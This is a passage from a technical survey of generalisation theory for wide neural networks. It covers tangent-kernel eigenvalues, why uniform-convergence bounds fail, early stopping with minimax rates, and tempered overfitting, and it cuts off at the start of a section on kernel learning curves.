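The smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, λ_min, is at most that of the 2×2 kernel matrix of any pair of inputs, which goes to zero with the angle between them. In a fixed input dimension, inputs with a continuous distribution get closer together on the sphere as the sample grows, so λ_min goes to zero. This happens slowly in high dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving the typical angle between neighbours takes about 2⁹ = 512 times as much data.

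Su and Yang (2019), in *On Learning Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, studied the effect on training speed. They proved that the eigenvalues of H/n approach those of an operator that depends only on the input distribution. The operator's eigenvalues tend to zero, so the smallest eigenvalue of H/n also tends to zero as n grows. For the kernel here, this also follows from the trace, which gives λ_min ≤ 1/2 and therefore λ_min/n ≤ 1/(2n). The largest eigenvalue of H grows in proportion to n, so the step size must be at most order 1/n. The reduction in the residual that the 2018 theorems guarantee per step therefore vanishes as the sample grows.

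Su and Yang also questioned the 2019 test-error bound. If the labels lie along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, the main term is √(2/λ_min), which is at least 2. They concluded that the bound need not go to zero with more data without some assumption about the target function.

They obtained a positive result under such an assumption. Suppose the labels are noise-free values of a function built from finitely many of the operator's eigenfunctions, such as a polynomial when the inputs are uniform on a sphere and the neurons have biases. Then a width of order n log n is enough for the root-mean-square training residual to fall to order 1/√n, at a rate that does not depend on n. Training takes only about log n steps, so the network does not have to fit the slow directions. This width is close to the width proportional to n that Song and Yang had asked about, but the result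 covers only a restricted class of targets and does not give an exact fit.

### Kernel models that fit noise and still predict well

Vacuous bounds are a shortcoming because networks that fit noise may still predict well, and kernel models had already given evidence of this. In February 2018, some months before the tangent kernel was named, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, fitted kernel models exactly to the training labels of six real and two synthetic data sets. The models predicted new data well, and stopping training early improved them little or not at all.

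They then added label noise, which gave them a known lower limit on the achievable error. In one synthetic data set, the inputs have 50 coordinates and the first one separates the two classes almost perfectly. Flipping 1% of the labels at random increased the RKHS norm of the fitted function by more than a factor of ten, but the error rate stayed at about 1%, the best possible. In another, the classes overlap and the best possible error rate is 15.9%. The classifier that fitted the training labels exactly stayed within 5 percentage points of the best possible rate, even with added noise.

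When many labels are random, a useful bound on the generalisation gap must fall within a narrow range. If 80% of the labels in the ten-class MNIST data are random, any classifier has an error rate of at least 0.8 × 9/10 = 72% on labels with the same noise, while guessing gives 90%. Belkin and colleagues' classifiers still did clearly better than guessing. Since their training error is zero, a valid and useful bound on the gap has to fall between 0.72 and 0.90, so even an extra factor of 1.3 would make it useless.

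They also proved that the norm must grow quickly for smooth kernels such as the Gaussian. With noisy labels, a function that classifies all the training data correctly, and a fixed share of it with some margin, has norm at least A·exp(B n^(1/d)), where d is the input dimension and A and B are constants. The proof uses uniform convergence. Noise keeps the expected loss of every function above some positive number. If the ball of functions with norm at most R had small capacity relative to n, every function in it would also have a positive training loss, so none could fit the data. A ball that contains a fitting function must therefore have capacity at least of order n. Its capacity is only of order (log R)^d, so R must be exponential in n^(1/d). The usual kernel bounds contain a power of the norm divided by a power of n, and therefore diverge as n grows.

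The exponential rate does not carry over to the tangent kernel of a ReLU network, which is not smooth. In Belkin and colleagues' experiments, the closest counterpart of a ReLU network was the Laplacian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖/s), where s sets the scale. Training with it took 7 passes through MNIST to fit random labels and 4 to fit the true ones, compared with 873 and 20 for the Gaussian kernel. For the ReLU tangent kernel, the calculation above guarantees only that the squared norm grows in proportion to n, but that is enough to stop the bound from falling.

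### Norms that grow without added noise

Norms can also grow without label noise. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST subsets of different sizes, with the original labels. The main network had depth 5 and 1,024 neurons per layer. They trained it with the cross-entropy loss, updating the weights after each example, until it classified 99% of the training images with a margin of at least 10.

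The test error fell as n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training examples. The distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most each layer can stretch a vector) grew in proportion to n. Two well-known bounds from 2017, by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and by Neyshabur and colleagues, have these quantities in the numerator. Both bounds grew as n^0.68, so the guarantees became weaker with more data.

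The result depends on the training settings, which Nagarajan and Kolter also varied:

- With batches of 32 examples, the bounds fell as n^(−0.23), about half as fast in the exponent as the test error.
- With one hidden layer of 50,000 neurons, the bounds were almost flat, falling at best as n^(−0.066), while the test error fell as n^(−0.35).
- With the squared loss, which has a minimum at a finite distance, the distance still grew as about n^0.35, and the test error fell as n^(−0.38).

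The last case is the closest to the theorem of Arora and colleagues, whose main term is proportional to the distance divided by √n. With these exponents, that term would fall as n^(−0.15). Sixteen times as much data would reduce the bound by a third and the test error by two thirds. These networks were far narrower than the theorem requires, so the comparison concerns the form of the bound and does not test the theorem.

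### A classifier that fails on a copy of its training set

Nagarajan and Kolter attributed the vacuous bounds to uniform convergence itself. They constructed a problem in which gradient descent finds a linear classifier that generalises well, but uniform convergence gives a vacuous bound even for the smallest class that could contain it.

1. *The data.* The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has a signal part, 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, and a noise part, which consists of D independent Gaussian numbers with variance 32/D. The squared length of the noise part is therefore close to 32.
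2. *Training.* The weights start at zero, and each example contributes one gradient step of size 1 that raises y times the output. The final weights are 2nu on the signal part and the sum of all the noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, on the noise part.
3. *A new input.* The signal part contributes 4y to the output. The noise part contributes a random number with standard deviation 32√(n/D), because the new noise vector is almost perpendicular to the old ones. With D = 1,000n, the standard deviation is about 1, and the classifier errs on about 4 inputs in 100,000.
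4. *A training input.* The weights contain this input's own noise vector, which adds 32. The label times the output is about 4 + 32 = 36, so the classifier fits every training example.
5. *The flipped copy.* Now reverse the sign of the noise part of every training input, and keep the signal parts and labels. Each input's own noise vector contributes −32 instead of +32. The label times the output is about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets every example in the copy wrong.

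A Gaussian vector and its negative have the same distribution, so the flipped copy is as likely a training sample as the original. A uniform bound with confidence 1 − δ may ignore a set of unrepresentative samples with total probability δ, but the set must be the same for all classifiers. The original sample and its copy each fall in this set with probability at most δ. With high probability, the classifier trained on the original also has a small test error, at most ε, and misclassifies every point in the copy. For δ below 1/4, there must therefore be a sample for which both of these hold and neither the sample nor its copy is in the ignored set. This classifier has an error rate of 1 on the copy and a test error of at most ε, so the worst gap in the class is at least 1 − ε.

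The class contains only classifiers that gradient descent outputs on typical samples, and each has a test error of at most ε. Knowing more about which solutions gradient descent tends to find therefore cannot make a bound of this kind useful.

Two further examples are closer to neural networks. One is an infinitely wide network with exponential activation functions. Only its output weights are trained, so it is a fixed-kernel model, and each training example (x, y) adds y·exp(‖(x + z)/2‖²) to the output on an input z. The noise in this example needs only on the order of log n dimensions. The other is an ordinary ReLU network with 100,000 neurons, trained to tell apart two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell roughly as 1/√n. When Nagarajan and Kolter moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all of these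 points, even with about 65,000 of them. This second result is experimental and depends on the set-up, since with an outer radius of 2 the network classified the moved points perfectly.

### Does the construction reach the tangent-kernel bound?

The proof covers two-sided bounds, which limit how far the training and test losses can differ in either direction. The random signs in the Rademacher complexity R are symmetric, so R also limits how far the training loss can exceed the test loss, even though the Rademacher bound for test error looks one-sided. R must therefore be large for a problem like the linear one, and any bound that depends on R, including that of Arora and colleagues, fails there.

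The linear problem changes with n, however. The signal vector u has length 1/√n, so the linear function that returns the label has a weight vector of length √n/2. This growth in the target's norm cancels the factor 1/√n in the complexity bound. In the theorem of Arora and colleagues, a fixed target such as a linear or quadratic function keeps y·H⁻¹y below a constant. R and the two-sided gap then fall as 1/√n, so there can be no flipped copy on which the network fails. The construction shows that uniform convergence can fail to explain good generalisation, but it does not invalidate the 2019 results on learnable functions.

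Bartlett and Long raised a different objection. A uniform bound fails because a good classifier performs badly on the flipped copy, but a guarantee of good performance requires only that bad classifiers rarely perform well on the training data. Nagarajan and Kolter had acknowledged that their argument does not apply to purely one-sided bounds, but they knew of no easy way to make the existing tools one-sided.

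### Applying uniform convergence to a substitute

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accepted that the learned predictor may not belong to any class with a small two-sided gap. They compared it with a substitute predictor that does. The gap of the learned predictor h is the sum of three terms, for any substitute q:

1. the test loss of h minus the test loss of q,
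2. the test loss of q minus its training loss, and
3. the training loss of q minus the training loss of h.

Uniform convergence is needed only for the second term. A good substitute fits the training data slightly worse than h but depends less on which training sample was drawn.

One of their examples is a simplified version of the flipped copy. Inputs are strings of 2d bits, and the classifier errs on an input only if flipping all its bits gives a training input. Its test error is at most n/2^(2d), but a two-sided uniform bound is close to 1. The substitute redraws the first k bits of every training input at random. For strings of 100 bits and 1,000 examples, their bound on the gap is about 0.014 for k = 20 and 0.00001 for k = 30.

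Their other example is linear regression with more features than examples, Gaussian inputs and noise of variance σ². The learned predictor is the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly. Negrea and colleagues proved that for any class of predictors likely to contain it, the worst two-sided gap exceeds 1.5σ² for arbitrarily large samples. The true gap approaches σ² when the eigenvalues of the input covariance meet a condition that Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler had called benign. The substitute here, the shortest weight vector that fits the labels with the noise removed, gives the correct limit, σ², for the expected test loss. Their first version claimed this under slightly weaker conditions, but Alexander Tsigler found an error, and the corrected theorem assumes the benign condition.

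The theorem covers only linear regression, but the substitute also makes sense for the tangent kernel. If the kernel stays constant and the initial output is zero, the trained network's prediction is k(x)·H⁻¹g + k(x)·H⁻¹ξ. The first part is what training on clean labels would produce, and the argument of Arora and colleagues bounds its error using g·H⁻¹g, which does not include the noise. The second part is the fitted noise, whose average square is σ²‖H⁻¹k(x)‖². A norm bound on the first part does not limit the second, which needs a separate analysis based on the kernel's spectrum. The substitute can explain why a predictor generalises, but it cannot certify that it does, because computing it requires the clean labels, which are unknown.

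### Bounds that use only the learned model

Bartlett and Long showed that a class of computable bounds must sometimes be loose for least-norm linear regression that interpolates noisy data. The class contains every bound on the excess risk (the test loss minus the lowest achievable loss) that depends only on the learned model, the sample size n and the confidence level, provided the bound holds for a broad family of distributions and does not get much worse when n changes by a factor of up to two. For some Gaussian input distributions, the true excess risk is at most of order 1/√n, but for most sample sizes any such bound exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least one half.

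The proof compares two settings. In the first, the inputs are Gaussian in roughly n² dimensions, no input repeats, and fitting the noise is harmless. In the second, a few multiples of n inputs are drawn once, and all training and test examples come from that list. A sizeable fraction of the listed inputs then appears exactly once in the training sample. The fitted model reproduces the noisy labels of these inputs, so it makes avoidable errors when they come up at test time. When an input appears several times, the least-norm model depends only on the average of its labels. After this averaging, a sample from the second setting has the same distribution as one from the first, apart from a small change in the noise and a random sample size. The learned model therefore cannot be used to tell which setting produced it. A bound that is valid in the second setting has to be large, so it is also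 large in the first.

The theorem covers only linear regression, but the main term of Arora and colleagues' bound has the same form. The quantity √(y·H⁻¹y) is the norm of the learned function, so the main term depends only on that function and n.

### Restricting the class to exact fits

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, took the opposite route and made the class smaller. They bounded the test loss only over predictors with zero error on the observed sample, as theorists had long done for noiseless problems. This removes the flipped copy, because the classifier that fails on the copy is not an exact fit to it. They proved that, for linear regression with Gaussian inputs of covariance Σ, all weight vectors w of length at most B that fit the data exactly satisfy

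test loss ≤ (1 + γ) B² Tr(Σ)/n,

where the loss is the squared error, Tr(Σ) is the average squared length of an input, and γ goes to zero as n grows. The proof uses Gordon's Gaussian minimax theorem to replace the random data matrix with two random vectors. In the simplified problem, an exact fit with weights w has a test loss of roughly at most (w·h)²/n, where h has the distribution of an input, and (w·h)² is at most B² times the squared length of h.

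The size of the constant is crucial. The shortest exact fit has length of about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/Tr(Σ)) if the true weights are w* and many directions share the variance of the inputs. Substituting this for B gives

test loss ≤ about (σ + ‖w*‖√(Tr(Σ)/n))².

The growing norm that makes ordinary bounds vacuous contributes exactly σ², the noise variance, which is the lowest loss any predictor can achieve. The smooth-loss theorem of Srebro and colleagues has almost the same form, but with a large constant and logarithmic factors. In one of Koehler and colleagues' illustrations, the noise variance is 0.5 and always predicting zero gives a loss of 1, so an extra factor of 2 would make the bound no better than that.

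Bartlett and Long's theorem is consistent with Koehler and colleagues' result. The theorem rules out bounds on the excess risk that do not use the training error or the noise level, whereas Koehler and colleagues bound the loss itself, for Gaussian inputs and predictors that fit the training data exactly.

If the bound is carried over formally to the tangent kernel, B² becomes y·H⁻¹y and Tr(Σ) becomes the average of K(x, x), which is 1/2. The bound on the squared error would then be y·H⁻¹y/(2n), a quarter of the square of the main term in the bound of Arora and colleagues. Label noise adds at least σ² to this bound, which matches the unavoidable loss. For the kernel matrix in the 1,000-point example, the noise adds 2.5σ², because a single large eigenvalue accounts for more than half of the trace. Koehler and colleagues have a sharper version that leaves a few large directions out of the trace,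 and omitting that one direction reduces the noise term to 1.0σ².

This theorem does not yet cover neural networks, because its proof depends on Gaussian inputs and tangent features, as nonlinear functions of the input, are not Gaussian. Koehler and colleagues expected a similar bound to hold more widely, but left other input distributions and deep networks open. They cite one result for regression on random features, a model closer to a network, where Yang and colleagues (2021) found that uniform convergence over exact fits gives non-vacuous bounds. It is unclear whether those bounds approach the lowest possible loss. Even a tight bound would be small only if fitting the noise adds little error on new inputs, which depends on the kernel's spectrum.

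## 2019 to 2026: stopping early and reaching the best possible rates

A network does not have to train until it fits the noise, and the residual equation shows what happens when it stops sooner. Take noisy labels y = g + ξ as before, with true values g and noise ξ of variance σ². Suppose that the kernel matrix H stays constant and the network's output starts at zero. After training time t, the output's component along the eigenvector vᵢ is (1 − e^(−λᵢt)) vᵢ·(g + ξ). Averaged over the noise, the mean squared distance between the outputs and the true values on the n training inputs is

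(1/n) Σᵢ [ e^(−2λᵢt) (vᵢ·g)² + (1 − e^(−λᵢt))² σ² ].

The first term in the brackets is the bias, which comes from signal that the network has not yet fitted, so it shrinks during training. The other term is the variance, which comes from noise that the network has fitted, so it grows during training.

Completely fitting one direction removes (vᵢ·g)² from the sum and adds σ², so it reduces the error only where the signal is stronger than the noise. Noise spreads evenly over all directions, while real labels lie mostly along the eigenvectors that gradient descent fits first. At some point in training, the network has therefore fitted most of the signal and the residual is mostly noise. In the earlier example with 1,000 points, 5% of the labels' squared length lay in the slow directions. If that part is noise, so that σ² = 0.05, the error against the true values is about 0.00007 at time 0.1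 and 0.05 at convergence. In 2018, Jacot and colleagues had already given this ordering as a reason for early stopping.

### Information and nuisance directions

Oymak, Fabian and colleagues (2019) used this idea to bound the test error in *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks*. They used the Jacobian, the matrix whose rows are the tangent feature vectors of the training inputs. Its singular values are the square roots of the kernel matrix's eigenvalues. For a chosen cutoff α, the eigenvectors with singular values of at least α span the "information space", and the rest span the "nuisance space".

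Their network has one hidden layer, a smooth activation function, fixed output weights and one output per class. The label of an example is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Training runs for a time of about Γ/α², which reduces every component of the residual in the information space by a factor of at least e^Γ. Write y_I and y_N for the parts of the label vector in the information and nuisance spaces. Then

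error rate ≤ 2‖y_N‖/√n + (c/√n) ( √(y_I·H⁻¹y_I) + Γ‖y_N‖/α ) + smaller terms,

where c depends on the activation function and the number of classes. The first term is the bias. The bracket bounds the distance the weights move, as in the theorem of Arora and colleagues. Because training stops early, a slow direction adds at most Γ/α times its share of the labels to that distance, however small its eigenvalue is.

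Setting the cutoff at the smallest singular value leaves the nuisance space empty and gives a bound of the same form as Arora and colleagues' bound. A higher cutoff allows a much narrower network, because the required width depends on the cutoff and not on the smallest eigenvalue, which may be zero. If the eigenvalues in the information space are of order n, a width of order log n is enough. Clustered data come close to this case. With 3 classes of 10 clusters each and no spread within clusters, the Jacobian has rank at most 90, however many examples there are.

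Oymak and colleagues illustrated the dynamics with a linear model that had 200 examples, 500 features and five directions of signal. The test error fell within the first few steps, then rose slowly because of the nuisance space.

The bound does not approach the lowest possible error when labels are noisy, because it compares the network with the noisy labels. Suppose there are two classes and 5% of the labels are flipped at random. The noise then has a squared length of about 0.095n. If nearly all of it falls in the nuisance space, the bound's first term is about 0.62, which exceeds the 0.5 error rate of random guessing, although the lowest possible error rate is 0.05. Showing that the network's error approaches the lowest possible value requires comparing the network with the true function.

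### The best possible rate

Statisticians make this comparison in regression, where y = f*(x) + noise for an unknown function f*. For the squared error, the excess risk of a learned function f equals the average of (f(x) − f*(x))² over new inputs. How fast it can fall depends on the kernel and on f*. Let μᵢ and φᵢ be the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions of the operator that H/n approaches for large samples, and let cᵢ be the coefficient of f* along φᵢ. Two conditions are standard:

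- *Capacity.* The sum Σᵢ μᵢ/(μᵢ + λ) is at most of order λ^(−γ′) for every λ > 0. This sum, called the effective dimension, roughly counts the eigenvalues larger than λ. If μᵢ falls as i^(−a), then γ′ = 1/a. The condition always holds with γ′ = 1, and a smaller γ′ means a faster decay. (The prime distinguishes γ′ from the margin γ.)
- *Source.* The sum Σᵢ cᵢ²/μᵢ^(2β) is at most some constant. A larger β means a smoother target. For β = 1/2 the sum is the squared RKHS norm of f*.

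Under these conditions the minimax rate is

excess risk of order n^(−2β/(2β+γ′)).

No method can reduce the excess risk faster than this for the worst target that meets the conditions. Gradient descent with a fixed kernel reaches this rate if it stops at the right time. The stopping time is a value of the effective training time t, which is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. The loss is divided by n, so the component along φᵢ decays at speed μᵢ.

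1. *Bias.* The unfitted signal is Σᵢ cᵢ² e^(−2μᵢt). Since μ^(2β) e^(−2μt) never exceeds (β/(et))^(2β), the source condition limits the bias to order t^(−2β).
2. *Variance.* By time t, training has fitted the directions with μᵢ above about 1/t. The capacity condition limits their number to order t^γ′, and each adds about σ²/n, so the variance is of order t^γ′/n.
3. *Balance.* The two are equal when t = n^(1/(2β+γ′)), and both are then of order n^(−2β/(2β+γ′)).

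A full proof must also control the difference between the sample and the population. The proof works for training times up to about n, and the stopping time is below n only if 2β + γ′ > 1.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates* that the i-th eigenvalue of the ReLU tangent kernel falls as i^(−(d+1)/d) for inputs in d dimensions, which gives γ′ = d/(d+1). Earlier proofs mostly required inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. Li and colleagues mapped each input x to the direction of the vector (x, 1), which lies on a sphere in d + 1 dimensions. They then proved that restricting the kernel to part of the sphere does not change the decay rate.

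Smoother activation functions make the kernel's eigenvalues decay faster. In *Uniform Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Vakili, Bromberg and colleagues (2021) found a decay of i^(−(d+2s−2)/(d−1)) for the activation max(z, 0)^s and inputs on the unit sphere in d dimensions. In 10 dimensions, γ′ is therefore 0.9 for the ReLU and 0.75 for its square. The RKHS also shrinks as s grows, so fewer targets satisfy the source condition with a given β.

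For a fixed β, the rate hardly depends on the dimension, but the smoothness needed to reach that β grows with it. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues, 2026) points out that, on a ball or a cube, a β of at most 1/2 corresponds to having β(d + 1) square-integrable derivatives. In 100 dimensions, a function in the RKHS therefore needs about 50 such derivatives. A function with only one has β = 1/(d + 1), and its rate is n^(−2/(d+2)). At that rate, halving the excess risk in 100 dimensions takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as much data.

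The best stopping time depends on β, which is unknown in practice. Li and colleagues proved that choosing the time with the lowest error on a held-out sample attains the same rate. The candidate times are 1, Q, Q² and so on up to n, for any fixed Q > 1, so there are only 14 when n = 10,000 and Q = 2. Stopping early also has an advantage over an explicit penalty on the squared norm, because the penalised method's rate stops improving once the target is smoother than a certain level, while gradient descent's rate keeps improving.

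### Local Rademacher complexity

Uniform convergence can reach the same rate for β = 1/2 with local Rademacher complexity, which restricts the supremum to functions close to the target. The Rademacher complexity of the whole RKHS ball is of order 1/√n for every spectrum. Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* that it is too large because the supremum covers every function in the ball, including functions with large errors, which a good learning algorithm rarely picks.

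For functions of norm at most 1 whose mean square distance from the target is at most ε², the local complexity is of order

R(ε) = √( (1/n) Σᵢ min(μᵢ, ε²) ).

Along φᵢ, the norm limit caps the squared coefficient at μᵢ and the distance limit caps it at ε², so the smaller of the two applies. Without the ε², the formula would give the complexity of the whole ball.

Repeating the argument then tightens the bound. A crude bound on the error restricts the class to functions within some distance ε of the target. The smaller class gives a better error bound, of order σR(ε), which restricts the class further. The process ends when ε² = σR(ε). If μᵢ falls as i^(−1/γ′), then R(ε) is of order ε^(1−γ′)/√n, so the final ε² is of order n^(−1/(1+γ′)), the minimax rate for β = 1/2.

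With 10,000 examples and one-dimensional inputs, where γ′ = 1/2, the local argument gives a bound of about 0.002 and the global argument gives 0.01, ignoring constants. In ten dimensions, the local bound is 0.008, so it is only slightly better than the global one. The method also requires the variance of each excess loss to be at most a constant times its mean, which holds for the squared loss with bounded predictions. The constants are large. The 2005 theorem that Singh and colleagues use multiplies the solution ε² by 704.

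Yang (2024), in *Preconditioned Gradient Descent Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks with Sharp Generalization*, applied this method to a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on labels with Gaussian noise. The proof writes the trained network as a function in the RKHS plus an error that is small on all inputs. Training stops just before σR(ε) exceeds ε², where ε² = 1/t and the eigenvalues of H/n replace μᵢ. One can therefore compute the stopping time from the training inputs and the noise level before training starts. The guarantee does not restrict the distribution of the inputs.

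For smoother targets (β = 1) and inputs uniform on the sphere, Yang multiplied each gradient by a matrix built from extra random inputs and proved a faster rate, n^(−2d/(3d−1)). This rate does not require the extra matrix. The formula above, with β = 1 and γ′ = (d − 1)/d, gives the same rate for ordinary gradient descent, and Li and colleagues proved it for networks with two or more hidden layers.

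### From the kernel to the network

Most proofs of optimal rates for networks now bound the distance between the trained network and the predictor that gradient descent produces with the infinite-width kernel, then apply a theorem about the kernel method. This works because the network's excess risk is at most twice the kernel method's excess risk plus twice the mean squared distance between their predictions.

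The distance has to be small on all inputs at once, since the excess risk averages over them. Earlier convergence theorems held with high probability for each fixed input, but the failure event could differ between inputs. Li and colleagues argued that two previous proofs of optimal rates, by Hu and colleagues and by Suh and colleagues, had overlooked this. They proved convergence on all inputs at once for deep ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, using the symmetric initialisation that pairs two copies of the whole network. *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on ℝ* had already proved it for networks with one hidden layer and one-dimensional inputs. Lai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Ability of Wide Residual Networks*, proved it for networks in which each layer adds its output to its input. With early stopping, all three kinds of network reach the minimax rate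 for targets in the RKHS.

The widths in these results are enormous or unspecified. Li and colleagues bound the distance between network and kernel by a quantity that shrinks only as m^(−1/12) in the width m, up to a logarithmic factor, so reducing the bound tenfold takes about 10¹² times as many neurons. They also require a width polynomial in n, 1/λ_min and other quantities, but do not give the polynomial's degree. The rates also require the network's initial output to be zero, because Chen, Li and Lin showed that a standard random initialisation limits the rate even for smooth targets.

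### An explicit width for deep networks

In June 2026, Zhou, Wang and colleagues obtained the first minimax rates for a single fully connected deep network with smooth activations, trained by gradient descent or stochastic gradient descent, in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*. Earlier rates for deep smooth networks applied to weighted sums of many small networks. The new result holds for inputs of length 1, labels between −1 and 1, and bounded activation functions with bounded first and second derivatives, such as tanh. Training changes all the hidden weights and leaves the output weights fixed.

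For gradient descent with effective training time t, the proof compares the network with the infinite-width kernel method in three steps:

1. *The network and its linearisation.* The weights move a squared distance of at most 4t. A limit on the network's second derivatives then keeps the squared difference in output to order t³/m.
2. *The linearisation and the network's initial kernel.* The linearised output follows gradient descent with the initial kernel, apart from small errors that accumulate to a squared difference of order t⁴/m.
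3. *The initial kernel and the infinite-width kernel.* If two kernels differ by at most e on every pair of inputs, the predictions of gradient descent differ by at most order t²e. The two kernels here differ by order √(d/m), so the squared difference is of order dt⁴/m.

The total is at most of order C^L d t⁴/m, up to logarithms, where L is the depth and C depends on the activation function. None of the steps uses the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, which drives up the widths in the 2018 theorems. The network matches the kernel method's rate once dt⁴/m falls below n^(−2β/(2β+γ′)). With t = n^(1/(2β+γ′)), this requires a width of

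m of order C^L d n^((2β+4)/(2β+γ′)).

Stochastic gradient descent adds an error of the order of the step size, and 2β + 5 replaces 2β + 4 in the required width. The table gives the results for n = 10,000, leaving out constants, logarithms and the factor C^L d in the width.

| β | γ′ | Excess risk | Effective training time | Width, gradient descent | Width, stochastic gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
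| 1/4 | 1 | 0.046 | 464 | 10¹² | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.002 | 464 | 2 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ |
| 1 | 1 | 0.002 | 22 | 10⁸ | 2 × 10⁹ |

Smoother targets need less training and therefore narrower networks. When β = 1/2 and γ′ = 1, gradient descent takes on the order of 100 steps over the full sample, or a million single-example gradients. Stochastic gradient descent needs only about 10,000 single-example gradients, but its network must be 100 times as wide.

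These figures show how the result scales. They are not guarantees at this sample size, because the theorem for gradient descent requires at least 2 billion examples when β = 1/2, γ′ = 1 and the failure probability is 0.01. Its bound also contains a factor log⁴(n/δ), which is about 36,000 at n = 10,000. For networks with one hidden layer, Zhou and colleagues cite a result by Nguyen and Mücke in which the required width grows much more slowly with n. In the same case, that width is of order d⁵√n, or 100 d⁵ at n = 10,000.

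Zhou and colleagues' initialisation pairs neurons only in the last hidden layer, giving the neurons in each pair equal input weights and opposite output weights. The effects of any change in an earlier layer therefore cancel at initialisation, so the tangent features of all the earlier layers are zero. The limiting kernel contains only the last hidden layer's contribution, and the earlier layers act as random features that barely change. The symmetric initialisation of Li and colleagues keeps the contributions of all the layers.

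In a small experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained networks of 64 to 512 neurons per layer on a quadratic function of five-dimensional inputs. As the width increased, the networks' predictions and test errors moved closer to those of the kernel method. These widths are far below what the theorem requires, which suggests that much of the requirement is an artifact of the proof.

The same transfer works for problems that contain regression. In November 2026, El Khoury and colleagues used it for bilevel least squares, in which an outer regression problem depends on the solution of an inner one. They trained a wide ReLU network for each level and stopped both early. Each network attains the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors, and the slower of the two rates limits the whole method. Because their analysis needs bounds on the average error, they replace the network's output with zero in rare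 cases where the high-probability guarantee could fail. On synthetic data with known smoothness, the error of the whole method fell with the sample size at the predicted rates.

### Training past the stopping time

If training continues until the network fits noisy labels, the optimal rates no longer hold. For inputs uniform on a sphere of fixed dimension, Li and colleagues proved that the excess risk of a wide deep network then falls more slowly than any negative power of n. Lai and colleagues reached the same conclusion for residual networks.

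The cause is easiest to see with one-dimensional inputs. *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on ℝ* (2023) proves that a network fully trained on n points nearly joins neighbouring points with straight lines, with a largest deviation of order 1/n². Between two points, the prediction is therefore close to a weighted average of their noisy labels. If the label noise has variance σ², the variance of the noise in this prediction averages about ⅔σ² over new inputs, and collecting more points does not reduce it.

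*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by the limit of their test error as the sample grows with the input dimension fixed. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest possible value, and tempered if it approaches a larger but finite value. It is catastrophic if the error grows without limit or, in classification, approaches that of random guessing.

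When kernel regression fits the labels exactly, the decay rate of the kernel's eigenvalues μᵢ determines whether overfitting is benign, tempered or catastrophic. If μᵢ = i^(−a) with a > 1, overfitting is tempered and the test error tends to aσ². If the eigenvalues decay barely fast enough to have a finite sum, as with 1/(i log² i), overfitting is benign. If they decay at least as fast as i^(−log i), as with the Gaussian kernel, it is catastrophic. Adding a fixed positive penalty makes the fit benign for all these kernels, and early stopping acts much like this penalty.

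For the ReLU tangent kernel a = (d + 1)/d, so the limit is (1 + 1/d)σ². In ten dimensions, fitting all the noise raises the test error by only about 10%. The increase is larger for a smoother activation function. With the square of the ReLU and inputs on the sphere in ten dimensions, a is 12/9 and the test error rises by 33%. Faster eigenvalue decay improves the rate with early stopping, but it also increases the test error caused by fitting the noise.

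The value aσ² comes from a non-rigorous approximation that treats the kernel's eigenfunctions as independent Gaussian variables. It closely matched results on synthetic data built to satisfy this assumption, but it is not exact for every kernel. In one dimension, the approximation gives 2σ² while joining the data points with straight lines gives 5/3 σ², so overfitting is tempered in both cases.

These results are consistent with earlier proofs of benign overfitting in linear regression, because most of those proofs let the dimension grow with the sample size. When the dimension is fixed, new inputs fall closer to noisy training points as the sample grows, so the fitted noise continues to affect predictions.

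Mallinar and colleagues found similar behaviour in ordinary networks much narrower than those in the kernel regime. They trained large convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles with some labels flipped. When the networks trained until they fitted every label, the test error levelled off above zero as the sample grew, and the plateau was higher when a larger share of labels was flipped. On photographs of house numbers, networks that stopped training at the best moment approached zero test error despite the noise.

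They also tracked one small network, with four hidden layers of 500 neurons, through training. Every label was 1 plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, so the lowest possible test error was 1. The test error came close to that value early in training for every sample size. It began to rise when the training error fell below 1, because the network could then reduce its training error further only by fitting noise.

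## 2020 to 2026: predicting test error from training errors and the kernel spectrum

A generalisation bound has to hold for every data distribution its assumptions allow, so it can lie far above the error on ordinary data. When the kernel is fixed, the trained network is an explicit function of its training data, and theorists can calculate its average test error instead. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) does this with methods from statistical physics. Its formula estimates typical performance but does not bound the worst case.

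The formula applies to kernel ridge regression, which picks the function f that minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + ρ‖f‖²,

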